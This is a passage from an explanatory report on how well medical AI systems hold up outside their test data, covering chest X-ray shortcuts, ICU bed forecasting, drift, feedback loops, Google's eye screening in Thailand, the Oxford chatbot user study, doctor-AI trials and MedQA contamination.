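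Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this effect in real data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of scans labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

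| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Sorting the pooled scans by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861. A separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. It detected the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions could also be used to identify the hospital.

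The pooled model still had the highest score in Indiana, so training on both hospitals did no visible harm there, but it would have been a mistake to expect a score of 0.931. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the comparison is imprecise.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, drawing 10,000 patients from each hospital. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and pneumonia raised the internal score and seems to have made the model worse elsewhere.

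Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers on its wards and in its emergency department, and a network could tell the two departments' portable scans apart every time. Pneumonia was present in 41% of the ward scans and 33% of the emergency department scans, so the type of scanner was a clue to the label.

### Shortcuts that outside tests can miss

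The hospital's identity is one shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but has no stable link to the illness. Testing at a new hospital exposes this cue because it no longer predicts the label there. Other shortcuts come from medical practice that is the same nearly everywhere. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, by inserting a chest drain, so many archived scans labelled "pneumothorax" also show a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier model with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

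A model that detects drains could pass external validation because other hospitals use drains too. But Zech and colleagues point out that it might miss a pneumothorax in an emergency patient without a drain, who most needs the diagnosis.

Models for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays had a similar weakness. Developers often took the positive and negative scans from separate datasets, so any difference between the datasets predicted the label. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models built this way owed most of their performance to shortcuts, and warned that external testing alone may not reveal the problem. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts even without a visible object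 as a cue.

Attempts to remove shortcuts have had mixed results. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that training a model to hide which hospital a scan came from helped inconsistently. Pretraining on unlabelled scans from several hospitals raised the AUROC at a new hospital by about 0.095. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that adds a single abnormality to a real X-ray. Training on these altered scans removed most of the shortcuts tested, but the model then tended to miss one abnormality when another was present, because only one had been added to each scan. Models trained on much larger collections still did better on outside data.

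*Mask of Truth* suggests that shortcuts don't explain all of the lost accuracy. Models trained on images with the diagnostic region hidden scored close to 0.5 on outside data, as expected, but models given only the diagnostic region often did little better.

Lasko and colleagues object to calling shortcuts cheating, because radiologists also want to know who ordered a scan and why, and a model that ignores such information may be less accurate. The objection is fair when the cue will mean the same thing wherever doctors use the model. Checking this requires testing the model in those places, which few developers of the newest models have done. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 50 large general-purpose biomedical models in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. Only 9.8% came with tests on data from external sites, and 31.4%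 had no robustness tests.

### Archived records are more complete than live ones

A model can also lose accuracy in the hospital that built it, because staff fill in parts of the record after the model has to make its prediction. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) studied this at University College London Hospitals in *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*. They built two models from the records of 38,656 operations to forecast how many intensive care beds the hospitals would need after planned surgery. The core model used 31 routine items, such as age, blood results and the planned length of the operation. The full model used 38 items, including some from booking forms and preassessment, the check-up before surgery.

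Hunter and colleagues tested both models on archived cases from 2023, then ran them silently for three weeks in 2024. They compared the models with the hospitals' existing method, which counts the intensive care beds that staff have requested in the EHR. The live figures below are for predictions made the day before surgery. The bed error is the root mean square error in the daily number of beds at the largest site.

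| | Archived cases | Live cases |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, core model | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| AUROC, full model | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Bed error, core model | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Bed error, full model | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Bed error, existing requests | 0.96 | 1.64 |

On archived data, the existing requests did best, followed by the full model and then the core model. On live data, the order was reversed. The full model relied on booking and preassessment fields, which were 85–95% complete in the archive but only 45–55% complete in live use, where the information was often not yet available. Laboratory results and details of the surgery were 90–95% complete in both.

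This is a small counterexample to the idea, suggested by the ImageNet results, that rankings carry over even when scores don't. The live test covered 710 operations and 81 admissions to intensive care, too few to calculate confidence intervals for the bed errors. The existing requests also beat both models at one of the three sites. The passage of time is probably not the cause, because both models had performed steadily across eight months of archived test cases.

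### Six years in one emergency department

Eight months may be too short to see drift, or gradual distribution shift. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, followed a model for much longer, using past records from an emergency department in Western Australia. When a nurse first assesses a patient at triage, the model predicts whether the patient will need a hospital bed. They built it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023.

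The AUROC was 0.860 on the original data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, so it showed no decline. But the average error in the daily bed forecast rose from 0.04 to 7.4 beds, in a department that admitted roughly 62 patients a day. AUROC does not measure calibration, and the bed forecast depends on calibration because it adds up the predicted risks.

The recorded reasons for patients' visits changed the most over the six years, and patients tended to return sooner. Performance was worst in early 2022, during the state's first major COVID-19 wave. Changes in record-keeping can shift data too. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* found that in a large intensive care dataset, the data for both survivors and non-survivors changed after a switch to a new set of diagnosis codes.

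AUROC can fall even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 X-ray model had an AUROC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a set that ran almost a year longer.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

A model used to guide treatment can change the data. For example, a model might flag 100 of 1,000 patients as having a 40% risk of septic shock and give the other 900 a risk of 5%. If nobody acts on the flags, 40 flagged patients and 45 of the others go into shock, so the PPV is 40% and the AUROC is 0.70. If staff treat every flagged patient and the treatment halves their risk to 20%, 20 flagged patients go into shock.

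The alerts have prevented 20 cases, but the model's measured performance is worse. It predicted 40 cases in the flagged group and only 20 occurred, so it appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. The PPV has dropped to 20% and the AUROC to 0.61. If the developers retrain the model on these records, the new model will predict a 20% risk for such patients. If the alert threshold is 30%, it will stop flagging them, staff will stop giving the extra treatment, and the risk will return to 40%.

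*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a model becoming a victim of its own success. The most useful models may look the least accurate after deployment.

A prediction can also have the opposite effect and help to bring about a bad outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because their outlook is better. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it would have helped.

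Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive for six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, only 30 of the fast group survive. Twenty more patients die, but the AUROC rises to 0.70 because the survival gap between the groups is wider.

Interpreting a change in AUROC after deployment requires knowing who received treatment before and who receives it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. A fall in AUROC is a sign of benefit if the hospital treated no one before and now treats high-risk patients, while a rise is a sign of harm if it treated everyone before and now treats only those with a good outlook.

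They also prove a result about calibration. If a model guides treatment and is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every type of patient x,

π₀(x) = π_f(x) or P(Y₁ = 1 | x) = P(Y₀ = 1 | x)

Here π₀ and π_f are the treatment rules before and after deployment, and Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without treatment. In words, either the model did not change the patient's treatment or the change made no difference to the outcome, so the model was useless for deciding treatment. This does not apply to every use of a prediction. A forecast of how many patients will need a bed can be useful without changing that number, and a hospital wants such a forecast to be well calibrated.

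Treatment can also affect patient records before any model exists. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model that predicted deaths from pneumonia among hospital patients. Patients with asthma were more likely than others to survive because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model was right about patients who received the usual hospital care, but its developers wanted to know who could safely go home, and sending patients with asthma home would have been dangerous.

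Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that estimate a patient's risk under a stated treatment. Such estimates require either data from randomised trials or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

### Models that kept their accuracy

Some models remain accurate in new places. Duke Health, a US health system, developed the Sepsis Watch model to detect sepsis early. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites.

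Some of that is probably because many emergency patients are easy to classify, which also helped Epic's second model. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25, so false alarms would still be common. But Valan and colleagues' results show that a sepsis model can rank patients well in a health system that did not build it.

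*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* also reports only a modest drop in AUROC when the model was tested prospectively on surgical inpatients, and performance remained high. Even in Zech and colleagues' study, the two models trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospitals where they were trained, although with 39 cases only a large drop would have been statistically significant.

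These studies suggest that a model often still ranks patients well at a new hospital or a few years later. There is weaker evidence that its predicted risks stay accurate, and neither the Sepsis Watch result nor the Australian AUROC is a reason to trust those risks.

### What local retraining can and cannot repair

Retraining a model on a hospital's own patients can correct for local prevalence, equipment and coding habits. Lasko and colleagues say that adding a new site's data to the training and test sets typically raises accuracy there to the original site's level. But the same model's predictions can again be nearly random at a third site. Hunter and colleagues therefore suggest that other hospitals use their method to build their own models rather than import the London model.

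Williams and colleagues found that retraining the Australian model every six months raised its average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893 and cut the average bed error from 7.4 to 4.0. Retraining it every three months was no better. Even with retraining, the bed error grew over the six years. One possible reason is that each retraining used all the data since 2016, so recent changes had little effect on the model.

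Retraining on archived records will not fix a model whose inputs are missing in live use, because those fields have been filled in by the time the record is archived. The developers would need copies of each record as it stood when the model made its prediction. Retraining also does not remove a shortcut that works within the hospital, such as using the difference between ward and emergency scanners. A small hospital may also have too few cases for retraining.

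Feedback is even harder to deal with. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes the introduction of Sepsis Watch at Duke, warns that the alerts may prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis, and that any retraining will have to account for this. Once staff treat every flagged patient, the records no longer show what would have happened to them without treatment. A hospital could find out by withholding the alerts from randomly chosen wards, the design that Balcarcel and colleagues and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for measuring whether a model helps patients.

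## What happens when clinicians and patients use an accurate system?

Epic's sepsis model runs in the background on data that hospital staff record anyway. Other systems depend more on people. A nurse has to take a photograph that the software can read, or a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, and then somebody has to act on the answer. Researchers have studied these steps in detail for an eye-screening system that Google tried in Thailand and for chatbots that members of the British public used in an Oxford experiment. Others have compared how doctors do on written cases with and without AI.

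### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes, and it can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Half the specialists work in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). Nurses in the national screening programme photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who can take up to ten weeks to reply.

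The same study used a static dataset to test an algorithm that could do the specialist's reading. The 25,326 photographs came from the Thai programme itself, but all were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge. Google then installed a system of this kind in Thai clinics, where it could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

Google's researchers studied the system in two ways. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the fieldwork ran alongside a study of the system's performance, so the two papers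 describe much the same deployment.

The system was trained on high-quality scans and rejected any image below a set standard. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit rejected images, and rejections frustrated them when they could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but "for the first two hours we could only screen 10".

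Rejected images also caused problems for patients. At first, the study referred everyone with an unreadable image to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Google's team then changed the rules so that a specialist reviewed the unreadable images and the patient's records before any referral.

When the pictures were clear, nurses could use the system to identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

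### How the system could be accurate and still waste people's time

Accuracy carried over well to the Thai clinics. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues compared the system with the regional retina specialists who checked each image, and scored both against the verdicts of a separate group of specialists. The figures are for sight-threatening retinopathy.

| | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
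| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| PPV | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system caught more of the dangerous cases than the specialists did, with about the same specificity. But a patient benefits only if the system can read the picture, the reading is right and the patient then gets to a specialist, and the 94.7% figure measures only whether the reading is right.

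Suppose nurses photograph 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sight-threatening disease, and the system cannot read the pictures of one patient in five. (The reported figure was one-fifth of images, so the share of patients may have been different.) For everyone else, the system has the sensitivity and specificity in the table. The clinic refers every patient with an unreadable picture, as happened at first in the study.

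| | Ill patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Referred because the system found disease | 73 | 33 |
| Referred because the picture was unreadable | 20 | 180 |
| Not referred | 7 | 687 |

Among patients with readable pictures, 73 of the 106 referrals are correct, a PPV of 69%. Among all referrals, only 93 of 306 are correct, or 30%. Unreadable pictures cause more than five times as many needless trips as wrong readings do, so it made sense to have a specialist look at the unreadable pictures first.

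If 60% of referred patients make the trip, 56 of the 100 ill people reach a specialist. A system that never misread a clear picture would raise that number to 60. If 80% made the trip, 74 would reach a specialist with the existing system. At this level of accuracy, the clinic gains more from helping patients travel than from a better model.

The 60% is invented, and the main gap in the evidence is that the real figure is unknown. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the accuracy study, Yuan and Lee (2022) call the idea that more patients follow up after an instant result "implied but unproven". They add that a specialist may not be available for those who do. Staff in the accuracy study referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, but that total combines disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so we can't tell from it how many people travelled because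 of an unreadable image. The study also left out patients whose eyes nurses could not photograph at all.

Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings with its model worldwide. Google and its partner Perceptra plan to support about a million screenings in Thailand over ten years, at no out-of-pocket cost to patients. Clinics evidently find the system workable, but the number of screenings doesn't show how many patients received treatment in time.

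### An experiment with 1,298 members of the public

Chatbot users decide what information to give the system. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls their experiment the largest user study of LLMs that help the public with medical decisions.

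Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose what to do on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider. Participants' answers about conditions counted as correct if they included at least one from this list.

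Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the 1,298 participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 answers.

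The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the LLM users' odds of naming a relevant condition, so if a third of the LLM users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors would want to rule out.

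Using a chatbot made no clear difference to whether people chose the right course of action, which matters more in practice than naming the disease. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models working alone were also weaker at this task than at naming the disease, choosing correctly in 56.3% of cases. The chatbots did leave people with a poorer idea of what might be wrong.

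Part of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may come from the scoring. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so longer lists were more likely to contain a match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring can't explain why the control group beat the LLM users, since both groups were people answering the same questions.

### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to tell whether a model failed to suggest a condition or the user failed to keep it.

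| A relevant condition appeared in... | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's answer, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| the model's side of a chat with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models' success rate fell from 95% to about 69% when a person explained the problem. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited what the model was likely to say. A doctor would have taken a history, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

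The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Small differences in wording could also have large effects. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

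The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. About 69 in 100 chats contained one, but at most about 34 in 100 final answers did, so users dropped at least half of the correct suggestions. Users had no easy way to tell which suggestions were correct. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per chat on average, and only 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

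Of the three models, Command R+ did worst on its own and best in conversation with users. The differences in conversation are within the margin of error, so its lead there may be chance. Still, a hospital or health service that had picked a model by its solo score would have had no reason to expect better results from users.

### Exam questions and simulated users did not predict the results

Developers could avoid the cost of recruiting 1,298 people if a cheaper test gave the same results. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests. For the first, they picked 236 questions from the exam benchmark MedQA that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. They then compared each model's score on a topic with the results of the people who had used that model on the matching scenario. The exam scores greatly overstated how well users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions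 while its users scored below 20%. There was also little correlation between exam scores and users' results, but some topics had very few questions, with only six for tinnitus, so the comparison could have missed a modest correlation.

The other test replaced the participants with software. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people but less often than the models alone, which did so in 94.9%. They chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases, almost the same as the models' 56.3% without any user.

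The simulation also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. If it had done so perfectly, real users would have scored ten points higher on any scenario where simulated users scored ten points higher, giving a regression slope of 1. The slopes for naming conditions were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, or no relationship, and those for choosing a course of action were between 0.20 and 0.33. Real users disagreed with one another about what to do, but in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users were either all right or all wrong. The simulation used one prompt and one model for every patient, so a better-designed one might match real users more closely.

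### How far the Oxford result still applies

The participants each earned £2.25 for acting as patients. They were not in pain or afraid, and would lose nothing by answering carelessly. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully because they can feel it, or might be too frightened to think clearly. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a search engine works well, and Bean and colleagues note that results might differ for rare ones.

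The age of the models is the bigger problem. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Users might benefit if models learned to ask for missing symptoms and put their most likely suggestion first, since both would address losses that appeared in the chats. More medical knowledge alone would not help much, because the 2024 models already had the knowledge to name a relevant condition in 95% of cases.

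Some work with 2026 models suggests that the format of a test still matters a great deal. Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the study had made the model pick from options A to D and kept it from asking questions. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios, written both in that exam format and as messages a patient might send. They attribute the failures to the format. But no live users took part, so the test did not include people who forget to mention their main symptom. Repeating the Oxford design with current models would show much better how the public fares now.

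### Doctors who work with AI

Doctors know which details matter and can judge a suggestion, but they gained little from GPT-4's accuracy in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion* describes how 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, either with their usual reference sources or with those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

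Later trials found larger gains. Everett and colleagues (2026) had doctors get the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, and both orders helped. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases with suggestions from GPT-5. *RareLens* (2026) presents a system for rare diseases and scores it on a demanding measure of success across the whole task. The last column below shows how much of the distance between unaided doctors and the AI alone the assisted doctors covered:

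share of gap closed = (with AI − without AI) / (AI alone − without AI)

| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% | 47% or 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% | 45% |

The scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. In every row, doctors did at least slightly better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. *RareLens* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which, similarly, people and AI together were less accurate on average than the better of the two alone.

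Several other trials found gains. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors made management decisions rather than diagnoses. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of the students' top diagnoses were correct with an LLM and 32.4% without one. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors took a course on using AI and then scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the control group.

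These studies differ in too many ways to show what produces a large gain. Training may increase it, and so may inexperience, since a student has more to learn from a good model than a specialist does. The measured gain also depends on the comparison group. Goh and colleagues let their control group use ordinary reference sources, but Bentegeac and colleagues' control group had none, which makes any help look more effective.

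### Why doctors leave good suggestions unused

Bentegeac and colleagues recorded each doctor's diagnosis before and after the AI's suggestion. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the doctors corrected their diagnosis in 85 of these (48%). Only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. That low number is reassuring, although GPT-5 was right so often that few doctors had much chance to be misled.

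Before they saw any suggestion, doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the control group. The AI group had somewhat less experience, and they may have put less effort into a first answer that they expected to revise. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found the same waste with more realistic material. They took cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at a teaching hospital, and asked 101 generalist doctors to write plans for six cases each. The doctors did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans were better when they had AI available, but still scored lower than those of many AI systems alone. Doctors who used the chatbot exchanged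 an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and often left out appropriate steps that it had suggested. They also thought of appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had missed. Adding its good suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced better plans than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 wrote.

That calculation counts only the good suggestions, which can be picked out only in hindsight. A doctor who accepts every suggestion will also accept the errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and images meant to explain the AI's reasoning did not fix this. How readily a doctor should defer to a model depends on how often it is right about similar patients, and its score on cases from elsewhere is a poor guide to that.

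Better presentation might help doctors tell good advice from bad. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that the format of advice had a large effect in radiology. A standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, though both results were compatible with no benefit. The timing of the advice seems to matter less. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found substantial gains whether specialists saw the AI's suggestions during their own reasoning or after it.

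The table does not show that the AI should work alone, because a written case gives the model facts that a doctor has already gathered and sorted. That step went wrong when the Oxford participants did it. For this reason, Bentegeac and colleagues do not conclude from their own trial that AI should work alone. They also cite Chen and colleagues' review of clinical LLM studies, in which LLMs beat human comparators in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Many of the reviewed studies used models that are now out of date, and none of the experiments with written cases could measure patient outcomes.

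## What do scores on medical exam questions show?

The exam questions that predicted the Oxford participants' results so poorly came from the benchmark MedQA. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) describe building it from real and mock licensing exams that were freely available online. The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the US exam, including 1,273 in the test set. For copyright reasons, they shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random, leaving four, so random guessing would score about 25%.

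In one example, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. The question lists unprotected sex on a recent trip, white blood cells in his urine and a negative urine culture. The answer options are the bacteria that cause chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the autoimmune disease lupus. The correct answer is chlamydia.

### Scores in late 2026

The best system Jin and colleagues tried on MedQA in 2020 scored 36.7%. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) put the human pass mark at 60% and the human expert score at 87%. GPT-4 reached 86.1% in 2023. By April 2026, according to Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, the top three models were within 0.15 percentage points of each other at about 96.5%, still led by OpenAI's o1 from 2024. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated, meaning that they are too close to the maximum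 to separate good models. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a later study in which Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing exam questions.

MedQA scores still vary among weaker models. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models in September 2026, and scores ranged from 67.5%, for a small model released in 2024, to 94.7%. The scores are therefore still useful to a hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers.

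Errors in the answer key also matter when the top models' scores are this close. Nananukul and Kejriwal used 3,076 questions from MedQA and three other sets, and found 107 that all 12 of their main models got wrong. In 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. Another LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65 of the 107. No doctor checked these verdicts, and models trained on similar text can share a mistake. Only 12 of the 107 questions came from MedQA, but they make up nearly 1% of its test set, which is more than the gap between the top models.

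### Questions the model may have seen in training

A right answer is poor evidence of medical skill if the model was trained on the question or its answer. This problem, called contamination, is a particular risk for MedQA because its questions were on public websites before the benchmark existed. Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

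Nananukul and Kejriwal had each model reconstruct questions from their answer options alone. The two best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time. Across the 12 models, accuracy was 88.4% on the questions a model could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. A model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions and scores 7.4 points higher on those gains about two points overall (0.25 × 7.4), so contamination of this kind would not explain a score of 95%.

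The method could miss questions that a model has seen but can't rebuild from the options. It could also flag questions that the model hasn't seen, if four distinctive options reveal the topic. The reconstructions that counted as matches shared only 18.5% of the original's words on average, so most were probably new questions on the same point rather than recited text. Easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct.

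Other methods use the probability a model assigns to a text, which tends to be higher if the text was in its training data. Dataset inference compares these probabilities for the suspect questions and for similar questions that can't have been in the training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested this method and two others on models whose training data were mostly known. Only 201 of 335 checks gave the right result. Dataset inference failed to detect MedQA's training questions in any of the seven medical models tested. It also gave false positives for a general model, perhaps because the suspect and comparison questions differed in style or difficulty.

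A further method uses the order of the questions. A model that has never seen a benchmark should find its questions about equally probable in any order, while a model trained on the published file may favour the published order. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, compared the published order of several sets of medical image questions with 10,000 random ones:

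p = (1 + number of random orders at least as probable as the published one) / 10,001

A very small p-value suggests contamination. On a public copy of the OmniMedVQA benchmark, all five recent models favoured the published question order and an older non-medical model did not, which is fairly good evidence of contamination. On another benchmark, PathVQA, one recent model favoured the published order, but so did the older model, which was unlikely to have been trained on the questions. This is probably because PathVQA lists questions about the same slide together. Without the older model for comparison, Xu and colleagues would have mistaken this effect for contamination.

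Researchers can use new questions to test for contamination without inspecting the model, but the new questions may differ in difficulty. Mercor, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, wrote 200 new questions to extend a public set of medical image questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public set and 64.7% on the new one, and four other models scored 12 to 21 points lower on the new set. The lower scores could come from contamination, harder questions or both. Doctors' scores on both sets would help show how much of the drop comes from harder questions.

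### Clues in the answer options

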